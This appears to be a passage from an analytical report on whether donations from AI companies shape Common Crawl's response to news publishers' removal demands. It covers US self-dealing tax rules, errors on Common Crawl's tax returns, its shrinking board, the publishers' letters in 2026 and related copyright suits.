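A donor can influence a charity without saying anything, because staff who hope for another gift may avoid decisions that would annoy the donor. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the same amounts two years in a row, so Common Crawl could reasonably have hoped for a third year of gifts when it was deciding how to treat publishers.

The timing suggests that the donations did not create most of the practices publishers object to. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the archive three years before its first known donation, and Common Crawl was offering its data to businesses as well as academics long before that.

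The timing is less reassuring about removals. Common Crawl seems not to have changed its old files since 2016, but the New York Times made its removal request only in July 2023, the year AI companies began donating. Common Crawl has therefore handled the best-known requests while taking money from companies that benefit if the articles stay in the archive. That doesn't prove the money affected its decisions, since rewriting petabytes of files would be expensive for any small organisation.

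The companies also did not need to pay for access, since the archive is free to everyone. They benefit if Common Crawl survives and keeps collecting as much of the web as possible, but Common Crawl had that goal before they donated.

The opinions of Common Crawl's leaders may explain its resistance to removing articles better than its funding does. Skrenta told Reisner that publishers "shouldn't have put" their content on the internet if they didn't want it there. Common Crawl describes its goal as an archive that is "universally accessible and analyzable by everyone". People who believe this would probably resist removing articles no matter who funded the organization.

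Donors can still have some influence when Common Crawl already shares their opinions. AI companies may choose to support Common Crawl because they like its approach, and their money then pays for more staff to promote it. It is very hard for outsiders to tell whether an organisation agrees with its donors or is afraid of losing them.

News organisations face a similar problem, because OpenAI has become the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. Tofel (2026) reports in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* that the company has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash in the last few years. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, opposes vetting donors for their politics or business practices, partly because accepting those who passed would look like an endorsement. Tofel still urges caution about OpenAI's money. Since newsrooms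 accept these gifts too, a donation from OpenAI is by itself weak evidence that the recipient has taken the company's side.

### The rules on self-dealing

American tax law restricts dealings between a private foundation and its disqualified persons, who include its managers and substantial contributors. The foundation generally may not sell or lease property to them, lend them money, provide them with services or let them use its assets. Such a deal is called self-dealing, and the disqualified person must pay a penalty tax on it.

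One exception covers goods and services that the foundation offers to the general public on terms at least as good as those its donors get. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore download the archive like everyone else. A private crawl for OpenAI, or a fast connection reserved for Anthropic, would not qualify. Both sides therefore have a legal reason to avoid special favours.

However, the rules don't stop Common Crawl from making general decisions that its donors like. Collecting more news sites or keeping old articles isn't self-dealing, because everyone gets the same files.

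Common Crawl's tax returns are poor evidence of whether it has followed these rules. Its answers about new substantial contributors appear to leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, and it also seems to have made a mistake about pay. For 2024 it answered "No" when asked whether it had paid any disqualified person, a group that includes officers, but the same return, as Siviq reproduces it, lists $386,569 in pay for three officers. The law allows reasonable salaries, and Common Crawl disclosed these a few pages away, so the mistake doesn't suggest that it was hiding anything. Whoever filled in the form may have repeated the answers from earlier years, when the board was unpaid and there were no AI donors.

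### A smaller board

Common Crawl's board appears to have shrunk since the AI companies began donating. The 2023 return still lists Elbaz, Spivack and Malamud. The 2024 return lists only two unpaid members, Elbaz as president and the venture capitalist Eva Ho as director. Elbaz worked two hours a week and Ho one, according to Siviq.

Spivack and Malamud together could have outvoted Elbaz, but Ho can't unless the paid officers (Skrenta, Lindahl and Birnbach) also have votes. The return doesn't show whether they do.

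A board of two probably makes it harder for a company to take control, because the founder still leads it and his family is still the largest cash donor. But it leaves fewer outsiders to ask whether Common Crawl should accept a gift or whether its staff are treating publishers fairly, and two members can easily agree on everything even when no one is pressuring them.

### Publishers' demands in 2026

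On 29 April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a trade association for newspapers, magazines and digital publishers, sent Common Crawl a list of demands. In its *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026), the Alliance wrote that AI developers fund the organisation. The Alliance calculated that over 60% of donations in 2024, and at least 8 of the 13 donors, had direct or close links to leading generative AI companies or data brokers.

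The Alliance didn't list the donors it had counted, and the percentage depends heavily on which ones it included:

| Donors counted | Given in 2024 | Share of contributions |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $500,000 | 34% |
| Also Microsoft, Hugging Face, Anaconda, Constellation and Skye Global AI | $620,000 | 42% |
| Also the Schmidt Foundation | $870,000 | 59% |
| Also CCIA, the technology trade association | $905,000 | 62% |

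The Schmidt Foundation's gift affects the percentages in the table most. Without it, even the broadest count comes to 45%. The Alliance describes the foundation as sponsored by "the Google founder", apparently meaning Eric Schmidt, but he wasn't one of Google's founders and his link to the gift is unconfirmed.

The Alliance's letter mentions funding only in part of a sentence and a footnote, although PPC Land put it at the centre of the complaint. The Alliance wants Common Crawl to remove articles when publishers ask, to forbid AI use of the archive, and to warn users away from the content of publishers who have opted out. None of its demands concerns donations. Some Alliance members had been waiting more than two and a half years for removals, although Common Crawl reserves the right in its terms of use to remove any content at any time.

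In the press release *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, the Alliance accused Common Crawl of "straying from its original purpose to enrich large AI companies". The evidence for a change of purpose is weak, since Common Crawl served businesses from early on.

Common Crawl's funding is most likely to affect its judgment when it considers the demand for a ban on AI use. A ban would forbid some of its largest donors from using the archive for their main business, and they might well stop giving. If the first eight donors in the table had given nothing in 2024, Common Crawl would have been about $729,000 short, and its savings would have covered two years of such losses. A ban might also cause trouble with Amazon, whose hosting programme favours open licences and gives machine learning as an example of a use. Common Crawl could see these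 risks without any of the companies mentioning them. It also has a reason of its own to refuse, since a ban would contradict its promise of data for everyone.

Another publishers' association, Digital Content Next, then sent a cease-and-desist letter telling Common Crawl to stop collecting its members' protected content and to delete what it already had, according to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026). The association accused Common Crawl of marketing the archive to companies that use it to build competing products. Its lawyers were also considering whether misleading statements about removals could be grounds for a legal claim. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

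Common Crawl has changed how it handles opt-outs more visibly than how it handles donors. In September 2025, before the Atlantic article, Common Crawl (2025) began publishing a registry of publishers who had sent it legal requests. In its letter, the Alliance asked Common Crawl to add sites from about 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). Tobitt found that by June the Alliance's entry listed more than 900 news websites. The registry shows users which publishers object, but adding a site to it doesn't remove old articles from the files.

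Skrenta wrote in his *Q2 2026 Update*, posted on 7 June, that Common Crawl was helping to develop a technical standard for websites to state their preferences about AI use. He didn't mention donors or funding. Common Crawl has continued to publish crawls. The October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

Copyright owners have mostly sued AI developers, and none appears to have sued Common Crawl itself. On 21 October 2026 the music publisher Reservoir sued Anthropic, alleging that it trained Claude on the lyrics to 853 songs through Common Crawl and two other datasets, according to PayAuthors' *Independent publisher Reservoir sues Anthropic over lyrics to 853 songs* (2026). Anthropic is one of Common Crawl's donors, but the case does not address whether its donations bought influence.

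A lawsuit against Common Crawl could create a new financial tie to AI companies. Common Crawl's terms of use require users to cover its losses if their AI work leads to a copyright claim. The News/Media Alliance reads this as a tacit admission that such uses are unlawful, though an organisation might want the same protection because the law is unsettled. If the terms bind OpenAI and Anthropic, Common Crawl could ask them to pay its costs in a case about their training. It would have difficulty paying for a long case alone. Its legal fees for 2024 were $2,168.
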